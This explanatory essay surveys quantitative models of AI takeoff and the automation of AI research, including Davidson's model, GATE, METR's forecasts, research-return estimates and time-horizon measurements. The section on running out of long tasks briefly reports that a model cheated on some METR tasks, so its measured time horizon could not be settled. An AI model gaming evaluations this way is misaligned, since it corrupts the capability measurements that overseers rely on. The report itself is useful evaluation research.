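The difficulty of the hardest tasks had the largest effect on takeoff speed, followed by the size of the gap. These were also the two inputs Davidson knew least about. When he lowered the median requirement for doing every task to about 10^31 operations, the median takeoff shortened from 2.9 to 1.7 years.

In Davidson's model, raising the compute requirement for the hardest tasks can lower it for the easiest ones. Suppose the hardest tasks need a thousand times more effective compute than Davidson estimated, but the requirement for 20 percent of tasks is unchanged. The requirements for the easiest tasks should also stay the same, but the model's code spaces them out in proportion to the gap between the 20 percent requirement and the requirement for the hardest tasks. The requirement for 5 percent therefore falls about twelvefold, and investors wake up more than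 two years earlier.

This also affects one of Davidson's main conclusions, that if the difficulty of the hardest task stays the same, a wider gap makes takeoff slower but brings full automation sooner. This holds within the model because a wider gap means useful AI arrives earlier and has more time to help. In reality, the same obstacle might both widen the gap and make AI less helpful. For example, if AI can't learn certain tasks because the data don't exist, those tasks could delay automation and hold back research in the meantime.

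The model leaves out data, delays in deploying AI, and delays in moving people to new work. It also assumes that, with 2020 algorithms, enough computing power could have produced AI able to do every cognitive task. If such AI requires a new kind of algorithm, the gap in effective compute is the wrong thing to measure.

### How the inputs have aged

Davidson's most cautious input was the speed of software progress. He noted that efficiency doubled every one to two years by most measurements, but he assumed a doubling time of two and a half years for the algorithms that matter most. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa, puts the rate of software progress in January 2026 at fivefold a year, or a doubling about every five months. Physical computing power was growing 2.6-fold a year, within the range that Davidson's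 figures imply, so software accounts for most of the difference between his figures and Kwa's.

Together, the two rates in METR's note imply that effective compute grows 13-fold, or 1.1 orders of magnitude, a year. At that speed, crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude takes about 3.6 years even if AI's contribution to research stops growing, compared with eight years in Davidson's calculation. The comparison isn't perfect, because the 2026 rate already includes some help from AI. The size of the gap is also still a guess, so better growth figures improve only one of the estimate's two inputs.

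METR estimated that AI could do between 25 and 50 percent of AI research tasks in January 2026, after very little automation before 2025. The period Davidson measures for AI research therefore seems to have started around 2025. Adding his median of 4.3 years puts full automation of AI research at about 2029 or 2030, and his fast and slow cases put it at about 2027 and 2040. These dates are rough because METR's estimate is an educated guess and Davidson uses a stricter definition of what AI can do.

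### GATE and the even spread of tasks

Davidson set investment by simple rules. *GATE* (2025), a simulation by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, instead uses an imaginary planner who chooses how much the world spends on chips, research, machinery and consumption, aiming to make people as well off as possible over time. Users can change the assumptions on a website and see how the results change.

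In *GATE*, *h* is again effective compute, though a model can also reach somewhat harder tasks by thinking longer, at a higher running cost. Automation begins when *h* passes a threshold *h*₀ and is complete when *h* has grown by a further *G* orders of magnitude. In between, the automated share is

*f*₀ + (1 − *f*₀) · log₁₀(*h*/*h*₀) / *G*,

where *f*₀ is the share that machines can do at the start. This is Korinek and Suh's bounded distribution. If *G* is 4, each tenfold increase in *h* takes over a quarter of the tasks that people do at the start, and if *G* is 8, an eighth.

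As in Korinek and Suh's bounded case, growth speeds up towards the end, whatever *G* is. A larger *G* lengthens the period of modest growth before that, but the final acceleration is just as steep. Suppose *h* grows tenfold every year. Automation then takes four years with a *G* of 4 and eight years with a *G* of 8. In both cases, the human-only share halves between two years and one year before the end. With *GATE*'s default σ of about 0.6, that halving raises the ceiling on the combined output of all labour tasks nearly sixfold.

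The ceiling again depends on whether displaced workers can change jobs. With 90 percent of tasks automated and the default σ, labour output can rise about 345-fold if workers move freely to the remaining tasks, but only about 35-fold if they can't move at all. *GATE* offers only these two extremes, and Epoch AI acknowledges that reality lies between them.

*GATE* is less informative than Davidson's model about takeoff inside a laboratory, because AI doesn't do the research in *GATE*. Better AI makes the economy richer, which lets the planner spend more on research. This feedback loop is slower than AI improving its own software. However, the planner also tends to make takeoff faster, because it invests with full knowledge of the benefits to everyone, whereas a real company earns only part of them.

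Epoch AI also acknowledges that effective compute is a single number of the kind Cunningham and Shetty criticize. The measure does not distinguish between methods that reduce the compute needed for tasks AI can already do and methods that let AI do new tasks.

### A schedule that never reaches 100 percent

METR's model drops the hardest task. Kwa wrote it as a simpler alternative to the AI Futures Model, a detailed forecasting model with 33 parameters, and cut the number to eight. Its automation schedule is a logistic curve in the logarithm of effective compute, which makes the human-only share

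1 / (1 + (*h*/*h*₅₀)^*k*),

where *h*₅₀ is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks in AI research. Once *h* is far above *h*₅₀, the share falls as *h* to the power −*k*, so the curve has a Pareto tail with *k* as its index. METR calls this exponent the velocity of automation and puts it between about 0.24 and 0.67. By the standards of the earlier examples, these are heavy tails.

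| Tail index *k* | Growth in *h* from 50% to 90% automated | From 90% to 99% | Years from 90% to 99% if *h* grows 13-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 27-fold | 36-fold | 1.4 |
| 0.33 | 730-fold | 1,300-fold | 2.8 |
| 0.24 | 10,000-fold | 24,000-fold | 3.9 |

METR assumes that tasks can't substitute for each other at all, so a laboratory with 90 percent of its tasks automated gets ten times as much out of its researchers. Improvements also get harder to find as software gets better, as in Jones's equation. In the median run, AI can do 99 percent of AI research in 2032. By 2035, research output in most runs is 300 to 3,000 times its starting level, and software efficiency is 1,000 to 10 million times its starting level.

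The model produces these enormous numbers without self-sustaining acceleration. With staff and computing power fixed, the loop would speed up only if *λ* times *k* exceeded *β*, where *λ* is the return to extra research labour. METR's highest values for *λ* and *k* are 0.35 and 0.67, which multiply to 0.23, while its lowest *β* is 0.3, so no combination within these ranges can sustain acceleration. If efficiency grew at a constant fivefold a year, it would improve about two-million-fold in nine years, which is within METR's range for 2035. Automation in this model mostly keeps progress from slowing down as improvements get harder to find.

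METR deliberately made several of these assumptions conservative. It left out improvements in AI's judgement about what research to pursue, which could make takeoff faster than the model predicts. It presents the result as a forecast of when automation will arrive, not of what happens afterwards. Higher values of *β* and lower values of *k* delay the 99 percent mark the most. The values used for both parameters are guesses, and Kwa says he spent only about 15 hours on the project. He would have liked to test the model on earlier years, but there was too little automation before 2025.

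### The same speed on different schedules

Davidson and Epoch AI assume there is a hardest task, while METR assumes there is none. The table shows the effect of this choice with everything else held the same. AI starts with 20 percent of the tasks, *h* grows 13-fold a year, and there is no further feedback.

| Schedule | 50% automated | 90% | 99% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread over four orders of magnitude | 1.3 years | 3.1 years | 3.5 years | 3.6 years |
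| Logistic, *k* = 0.67 | 0.8 years | 2.1 years | 3.5 years | never |
| Logistic, *k* = 0.33 | 1.6 years | 4.2 years | 7.0 years | never |
| Logistic, *k* = 0.24 | 2.3 years | 5.9 years | 9.8 years | never |

The even spread and the fastest logistic schedule both reach 99 percent after about three and a half years. The even spread finishes the last percent in about two more weeks, while the logistic schedule never reaches 100 percent, although the human share keeps shrinking. An observer who knew only that AI had gone from 20 to 50 percent in about a year and a half couldn't tell the even spread from the logistic schedule with a *k* of 0.33, which takes twice as long to reach 99 percent.

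Simulations are useful for showing how results depend on assumptions like these. They can also show that ordinary-looking rules lead to a result people thought impossible, such as explosive growth on a fixed budget. But they can't establish which schedule is true, and running a simulation 10,000 times only produces a range of results that reflects its author's guesses. Davidson inferred his schedule from brains and early language models, and METR chose the logistic curve largely because it is the simplest one that stays between 0 and 100 percent.

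*GATE* has an optional setting that adds this uncertainty to the simulation. The planner considers several schedules that are identical up to some level of effective compute, after which all but one plateau below full automation. The planner can rule out a false schedule only once AI has passed the point where that schedule plateaus. Until then, it must decide how much to invest without knowing whether the remaining tasks can be automated.

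## What past research shows about rising difficulty

The simulations depend on guesses about tasks that AI can't yet do, but one of their inputs, how quickly research problems get harder, has a long historical record. In many fields, economists know how fast a technology improved and how many researchers worked on it. If problems never got harder, a constant number of researchers could keep a technology improving by the same percentage every year. But the number of researchers has had to grow, and its growth rate shows how quickly the problems got harder.

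### Growth of efficiency divided by growth of effort

When efficiency and research effort both grow at constant rates, the returns to research, *r*, equal the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If efficiency doubles every year and effort every two years, *r* is 2. This rule follows from Jones's equation, in which more effort speeds up efficiency growth and higher efficiency slows it down. The growth rate stays constant only if these two effects cancel, which happens when efficiency grows *λ*/*β* times as fast as effort.

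Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared research effort with results across industries, products and firms. In every case they examined, research effort rose substantially while research productivity fell sharply. Their best-known example is the computer chip. Clancy recounts in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* that the number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for half a century. Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up this pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

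An 18-fold increase in research is a little over four doublings. If it took about forty years, density doubled about twenty times in that time, so *r* for chips is nearly 5. Each doubling of density took about 16 percent more research than the one before. Ideas can therefore get harder to find while returns remain high. Returns are much lower in the economy as a whole. Jones and Tonetti use a *β* of 3, which implies an *r* of one third if researchers don't duplicate each other's work. Each doubling of technology then takes eight times as much research as the last.

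### Why the threshold is one

Suppose AI takes over all research on AI software while the hardware stays fixed. Every doubling of software efficiency then doubles the number of AI researchers that the hardware can run. Each doubling also takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the last, so the time it takes changes by a factor of

2^(1/*r* − 1).

Progress accelerates only if *r* is above one, which makes this factor less than one. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives examples in which the first doubling takes a month. If *r* is 3, the next three take about 19, 12 and 8 days. If *r* is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, but software still improves about 30-fold in the first year, so progress can be fast for a while even as it slows.

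### Estimates for software

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, estimated *r* for several kinds of software. Later studies have adapted these estimates to AI research as a whole. One of them, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), simulates progress after full automation.

| What the estimate covers | Central estimate of *r* | Range | Source |
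|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | not given | Erdil and colleagues |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under constraints) | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 | Erdil and colleagues |
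| AI software, default in a simulation | 1.25 | wide | *GATE* |
| AI software, with growing hardware | not given | 1–4 | Forethought, March 2025 |
| AI software, with fixed hardware | not given | 0.5–2 | Forethought, March 2025 |
| AI software, with fixed hardware | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Forethought, August 2025 |

Most of the ranges include 1, so they don't show whether automated research would accelerate. Among the measured fields, only the range for logic problem solvers excludes 1, and today's AI doesn't run on that kind of software.

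The August estimate of 1.2 starts from the 1.4 for computer vision. Forethought doubles that to 2.8 because more efficient training also produces more capable AI, and raises it to 4 for improvements after the main training run, such as fine-tuning. It then lowers the figure to 3 because computing power for experiments would no longer grow, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get larger machines to design for, and to 1.2 because returns should worsen as software approaches its limits. The result is close to the starting figure mainly because these large guesses cancel out, with the upward ones multiplying the estimate by almost three and the downward ones dividing it by more than three.

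The starting figures are also uncertain, because it is hard to decide whose effort to count. The chess program Stockfish became much more efficient in 2020, when its developers adopted neural networks. That idea came from other fields, so a count of chess programmers misses the work behind it. Erdil and colleagues report that, in many cases, no available measure of effort explains progress significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of researchers can mislead if growth isn't steady. If the number of researchers stopped growing, efficiency would keep rising for a while and the ratio would become infinite, although the problems would be as hard as before. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, conclude that the debate rests on shakier data than most people realize and that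 experiments would do the most to improve it.

Even if 1.2 is right, the acceleration would be gentle. The August simulation assumes that doubling the number of AI researchers speeds up progress by only about 23 percent, because they duplicate work and share a fixed amount of computing power. With an *r* of 1.2, each doubling of software takes about 3 percent less time than the last, so the pace doubles only after twenty doublings, or a millionfold improvement. The simulation also lowers *r* steadily as software improves. *r* falls below one after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the limit, and progress then slows.

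Most of the speed in this median case comes from the switch to automated research itself. Forethought guesses that replacing each human researcher with 30 equally able AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast, would make software progress about eight times as fast, with a range of 2 to 32 times. It gives about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about a 20 percent chance that more than ten years would.

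### A threshold of 15 percent

These estimates concern research that AI has fully automated. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress is already accelerating by itself while people still do much of the work. They measure AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. For progress to accelerate by itself, they calculate, each additional point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. They estimate that the increase for recent models is about 9 percent per point.

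The 15 percent threshold depends on two inputs. The first is an *r* of one. A 2024 estimate is that training efficiency triples every year. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort also tripled, because the staff of leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year and the supply of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. The second is how much ability rises with training compute. Each doubling of compute has added about 4.5 points to the index, and they assume that doubling efficiency does the same, so one point is worth roughly 15 percent more efficiency. With an *r* of one, the next 15 percent gain in efficiency takes about 15 percent more research, so progress accelerates only if the extra point raises productivity by more than that.

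The 9 percent comes from comparing two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which is about 9 percent per point when spread over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated, which would make the true figure lower. The comparison is also inexact because the survey accompanied a different model, Claude Mythos Preview.

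However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. If the first eight points each raised productivity by about 3 percent and the last eight by 15 percent, the total would still be fourfold, but the latest models would already be at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the return to be rising, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. A month after this calibration, METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. That fits a rising return but doesn't show whether the acceleration can sustain itself.

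The threshold is just as sensitive to *r*. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate in which efficiency grows tenfold a year when it includes every stage of development, not only the main training run. If effort still triples, *r* is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7 percent, so the 9 percent would exceed it. They also cite an estimate that efficiency grows only 1.5-fold a year for small training runs, which would put *r* at 0.37 and the threshold above 40 percent. Effort may now be growing faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had risen 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in effort would lower *r* unless efficiency growth has also sped up.

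### Gains that depended on larger computers

The gap between 1.5-fold and higher estimates reflects the more basic objection that many software improvements help only on large computers. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed innovations from a small Transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Combined with published estimates for innovations they didn't test, these measurements accounted for less than a 100-fold gain.

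Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct a 3,360-fold gain in compute efficiency at the scale of leading models in 2023. This is an extrapolation, since their own models had at most 29 million parameters. Two changes that help more at larger scale account for 88 percent of the gain, measured logarithmically. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older design, to Transformers, which needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. The other was a better rule, known as Chinchilla scaling, for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data.

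If they are right, past estimates of *r* credit researchers with progress that also required bigger computers. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which ability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of compute and algorithm quality. If compute is 10, improving algorithm quality from 1 to 10 raises ability from 10 to 100. Improving it further doesn't raise ability until compute grows.

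They also reply that researchers may have developed methods that suit large computers because computers were growing. If compute stopped growing, researchers could look for methods that make better use of what they had, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate, which is a reason to doubt this reply. The reply shows that progress could continue on fixed hardware, but not how fast. An *r* measured while hardware was growing is therefore probably too high for a takeoff on fixed hardware, which is why both of Forethought's reports lower their estimates.

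### Computing power for experiments

AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and automation directly supplies only the ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the outcome depends on σ, here the elasticity of substitution between research compute and thinking. If σ is above one, automated research accelerates under the usual condition that *r* is above one. If σ is below one, fixed compute caps effective research effort, and progress keeps accelerating only if each improvement makes the next one easier to find. In that case, a constant number of human researchers would have been enough to produce the acceleration, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

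Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers over this period, so companies that could easily substitute one for the other should have bought much more compute per researcher. They did, which gave an estimate of 2.58. But when Whitfill and Wu counted experiments close to the size of the largest models, the estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The largest models had grown so quickly that the cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages. A σ of zero would mean that more research labor cannot make up for a lack of experiments.

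The second estimate has a serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of each company's training compute. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, but the method requires observed values of that number. They acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a separate estimate that experiments took about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. If the share has changed much over time, neither value of σ is reliable.

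A ceiling could also be high enough to allow a fast takeoff. Davidson's post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* calculates that, with a σ of about 0.83, unlimited thinking would still make software progress about 30 times as fast. Some evidence suggests that researchers can manage with less compute. Forethought cites interviews in which AI researchers expected to be only 40 percent slower with a tenth of their compute. OpenAI also predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that had used less than a thousandth of its compute. But small experiments are less useful for finding methods whose advantage appears only at large scale.

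### The time around the loop

Jones's equation treats feedback as continuous, so when *r* is above one, efficiency becomes infinite at a finite date (a vertical asymptote). But each cycle of designing a better AI and using it for research takes some minimum time, which rules out an asymptote. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord proves that this holds however large the gains per cycle are.

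For example, suppose ability starts at 2 and each two-month trip around the loop adds the square of current ability. Ability rises to 6, 42 and 1,806 within six months, but it remains finite at every later date. Ord thinks progress could plausibly accelerate while AI shortens the loop, continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once the loop can't get any shorter, and finally level off.

Forethought argues that training need not delay the loop, because developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A 30-fold gain could make training three times as fast and still leave ten times as much effective compute for a better model. When the August simulation includes this trade-off, its results hardly change. But the simulation sets no minimum training time, so it doesn't resolve Ord's objection.

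Ord also shows that measurements over a limited period cannot prove or rule out a future asymptote unless one assumes a particular equation for later growth. An *r* above one today is evidence of acceleration today, but *r* can fall, as it does on a finite list of problems with a Pareto tail.

### What an average cannot reveal

All these estimates of *r* average over problems that people have already solved. They measure how much research each doubling of efficiency took in total, but not which problems an AI could have solved. Suppose each past doubling came from nineteen routine adjustments and one new design. The estimate of *r* would be the same whether AI could find all twenty improvements or only the adjustments. If it could find only the adjustments, automated researchers would quickly finish them and then wait for people to come up with the next design.

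Real progress may have been even more uneven. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the 3,360-fold gain would have been only about 2.6-fold without the switch to Transformers and the better scaling rule. An AI that could have found every other improvement in their reconstruction but not those two would have contributed very little.

Research effort is also a poor measure of the ability a problem requires. A design that a small, talented team finds in a few months counts as easy in an estimate of *r*, but an AI that can do most of a laboratory's routine work may still be unable to find it.

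## Difficulty measured by how long tasks take people

Estimates of *r* can't show which research tasks an AI could do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced a more direct measure of AI's ability, the time horizon. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) used it to estimate how quickly AI is taking over research tasks and whether that is fast enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

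### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues first timed skilled professionals on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Picking out one kind of file from a list of four takes three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a financial program thirty times as fast takes eight hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of everyone who succeeded, so if one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the length is two hours. The original study used more than 800 human attempts totaling 2,529 hours.

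AI agents then attempt each task several times, and a program scores the results. For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve in which the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*a*).

Here *h* is the time horizon, since the chance of success is 50 percent when *t* equals *h*, and *a* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that agents succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks four to six times shorter than *h*, which puts *a* between about 0.8 and 1. If *a* is 0.86, an agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about 88 percent of twelve-minute tasks and 12 percent of twenty-hour tasks.

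The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, not how long the AI works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A task also has to be one connected piece of work. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one.

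The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) repeated the measurements with a larger set of 228 tasks. The horizon of the best models doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, every 131 days if the trend is measured from 2023, and every 89 days if it is measured from 2024. Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, with an uncertainty range of just under 3 hours to just over 12 hours.

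METR's estimate of how fast time horizons double is more reliable than its estimate of any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated both while allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3. It remains untested whether METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks. If it did, those tasks look shorter than they are, and the true horizon has grown faster than the measured one.

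### Running out of long tasks

The 228 tasks are almost too easy to measure the best models' horizons. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. Since May 2026, when it added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five tasks are that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. If the best models had a horizon of 16 hours in May 2026 and it kept doubling every 131 days, it would reach a working month, 167 hours, by about July 2027.

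Metavert reports that METR could not settle on a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 because the model cheated on some tasks. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

METR updated its tests in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities are still growing exponentially.

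Doublings at different lengths may also represent different amounts of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 AI systems to estimate how hard each task is for AI. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The trend with the 131-day doubling time starts with GPT-4, whose horizon was under four minutes, so part of the growth since then comes from this easier range. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially. But Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI ability has evenly spaced units, so an exponential curve on one scale could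 look quite different on another.

### From task length to the share of work automated

A longer horizon doesn't by itself tell us how much of AI research has been automated. That also depends on how much of the work consists of long tasks. Tadepalli connects the two by making four assumptions:

- A research task's difficulty is the time it takes a human expert.
- An AI with a horizon of *h* can do every task up to that length and no longer ones.
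- Tasks count in proportion to their length, so a ten-hour task is ten times as much work as a one-hour task.
- Beyond some length, the distribution of working hours has a Pareto tail.

The human-only share is then proportional to *h*^(−*k*), as in Korinek and Suh's model with a Pareto tail, but with task length in place of computation. Each doubling of the horizon multiplies this share by 2^(−*k*), so it automates the same fraction of the remaining work, 1 − 2^(−*k*). Tadepalli's central estimate of *k* is 1.31, which makes this fraction about 60 percent. If people still have to do half of the work, successive doublings cut their share to 20, 8 and 3 percent.

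### Two conditions for acceleration

Tadepalli's model has a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed stock of chips that run AI. Better technology lets AI do a larger share of research tasks, which he calls capability, and lets each chip do more work on those tasks, which he calls efficiency. Improvements get harder to find as technology advances, as in Jones's equation, and the tasks are complementary.

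He separates the two effects because the standard equation allows quantity to replace quality without limit. It implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

The table shows how much faster research gets, compared with people working alone, when σ is 0.5. AI labour is measured as a multiple of the human workforce.

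| AI labour | AI can do 50% of tasks | 90% of tasks | 99% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 55 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 93 | 926 |

Large gains in research require AI to do more of the tasks and also to supply more labour. If AI can do only half of the tasks, a thousandfold increase in its labour hardly helps, because research stays below the ceiling of 4. If AI supplies only as much labour as the human workforce, the laboratory has twice the labour it had before, so it can do at most twice the work, no matter how many of the tasks AI can do.

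In the long run, the amount of research therefore grows only as fast as the slower of two quantities, AI labour and the ceiling. For progress to keep accelerating with no extra people or chips, each of them must more than double whenever cumulative research effort doubles. Tadepalli calls the number of doublings of AI labour the *efficiency returns* and the number of doublings of the ceiling the *capability returns*. Both must be above one. Like *r*, they can be calculated from growth rates:

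efficiency returns = *g*(efficiency) / *g*(research)

capability returns = *k* · *s* · *g*(horizon) / ((1 − σ) · *g*(research)).

Each *g* is a growth rate, and *s* is the part of horizon growth that came from better software. The rest came from larger training runs, which a laboratory with fixed hardware couldn't repeat. Dividing by 1 − σ converts the rate at which the human-only share shrinks into the growth rate of the ceiling.

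In Tadepalli's model, AI research can accelerate without limit even though people always keep some of the tasks. Aghion and colleagues found steady growth in that situation because they assumed a constant rate of automation. In Tadepalli's model, better AI also speeds up automation, so the share of tasks left to people can shrink faster and faster.

The model leaves out two other uses of chips, training new AI systems and running experiments. It therefore can't show whether a shortage of computing power for either would prevent acceleration.

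### The estimates and the 49 percent

Tadepalli used the following inputs. The growth rates are continuous yearly rates, so 0.92 means growth of about 2.5-fold a year.

| Input | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency | 0.92 (2.5-fold a year) | 0.42–2.02 |
| Growth of research staff | 0.86 (2.4-fold a year) | 0.64–1.15 |
| Growth of the time horizon | 1.93 (6.9-fold a year) | 1.57–2.36 |
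| Part of horizon growth due to software, *s* | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 |
| Tail index, *k* | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 |
| Elasticity of substitution, σ | 0.61 | 0–0.83 |

The central values give capability returns of 3.45 and efficiency returns of 1.07. Each doubling of research effort therefore raises the ceiling about elevenfold but makes AI only about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the necessary doubling. The efficiency returns of 1.07 are close to Forethought's estimate of 1.2 for AI software.

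Tadepalli then drew all six inputs at random from their ranges 200,000 times. Capability returns fell between 0.60 and 8.22 in 95 percent of draws, and efficiency returns between 0.45 and 2.52. The first condition held in 85 percent of draws, the second in 56 percent, and both in 49 percent. Efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80 percent of draws, so efficiency is the more likely bottleneck if the inputs are right.

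The 49 percent is the share of draws that meet both conditions, and it depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose to cover the published estimates. He stresses that it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Nobody knows how likely the values within those ranges are. The data are also historical and come from different periods. Staff growth covers the years since late 2022, while the main efficiency estimate covers April 2024 to November 2025. A probability would also have to allow for the model itself being wrong, for example because experiments need more chips.

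The estimate of efficiency growth depends heavily on how the evidence is weighted, which is a matter of judgement. Tadepalli combined four estimates with rates of 1.17, 0.99, 0.92 and 0.09. The first comes from the falling price of running AI at a fixed score on a science test, and he gave it half the weight because it is closest to the quantity used in the model. The lowest comes from Gundlach and colleagues and includes only improvements that don't depend on larger computers. If all four had equal weight, the average would be 0.79 and the efficiency returns would be 0.92, just below the threshold. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth led to acceleration, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth.

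### How heavy is the tail?

The capability estimate looks more reliable, but it depends on *k*, which Tadepalli estimated from 96 tasks with measured human times. METR's researchers and contractors built these tasks to test AI. The tasks are not a sample of AI researchers' daily work, and their mix of lengths reflects what was practical to build and time.

His range for *k* comes from applying the same formula to different data. In the last two columns of the table, the other inputs stay at their central values.

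| Data | *k* | Remaining work automated per doubling | Time to cut the human-only share tenfold | Capability returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR tasks above 1 hour | 0.52 | 30% | 2.3 years | 1.4 |
| METR tasks above 4 hours | 1.31 | 60% | 11 months | 3.45 |
| Open-source programming issues above 4 hours | 1.87 | 73% | 8 months | 4.9 |

At a *k* of 0.52, each doubling automates half as much of the remaining work as at a *k* of 1.31, but the capability returns are still above one. They fall below one only if *k* is below about 0.38.

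The estimate of 1.31 comes from just 15 tasks, the longest of which takes 18.5 hours. The highest estimate is no more reliable, because the developers who supplied the programming issues were asked for ones that would take two hours or less. Neither set includes projects lasting several weeks or months, which matter most for the tail.

This gap in the data probably makes *k* too high. The formula treats the absence of tasks longer than 18.5 hours as a sign that such tasks are rare, but METR had just not timed people on them. Among tasks longer than 4 hours, the total hours are spread roughly evenly over the logarithm of task length, up to the longest task. A *k* near zero would produce this pattern if the data stopped at 18.5 hours, and the pattern also resembles Korinek and Suh's bounded distribution. With only 15 tasks, values of *k* around one are also possible, but the data can't rule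 out a tail heavy enough for the capability condition to fail.

Tadepalli compares his estimate with GDPval, a collection of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, some of which take hundreds of hours. GDPval gives an index of 1.34, which is close to his estimate, but he notes that the two figures aren't directly comparable. The index is based on the number of tasks, while his model uses hours, and this makes a large difference. If the number of tasks longer than *x* falls as *x* to the power −1.34, the hours they contain fall only as *x* to the power −0.34, because longer tasks contain more hours each. A *k* of 0.34 would mean that each doubling automates 21 percent of the remaining work and that the capability returns are about 0.9. This is also weak evidence, because GDPval is far from AI research and the estimate depends heavily on its single longest task, but it suggests a heavier tail than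 any in Tadepalli's range.

The central estimate also implies very fast automation. Suppose AI could do 25 to 50 percent of AI research tasks in January 2026, as METR estimated. With a *k* of 1.31 and a horizon that doubles every 131 days, AI could do 99 percent of them in the second half of 2027. With a *k* of 0.52, it would reach that point around the start of 2030. METR's simpler forecasting model has a median of 2032.

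### Why longer tasks are harder

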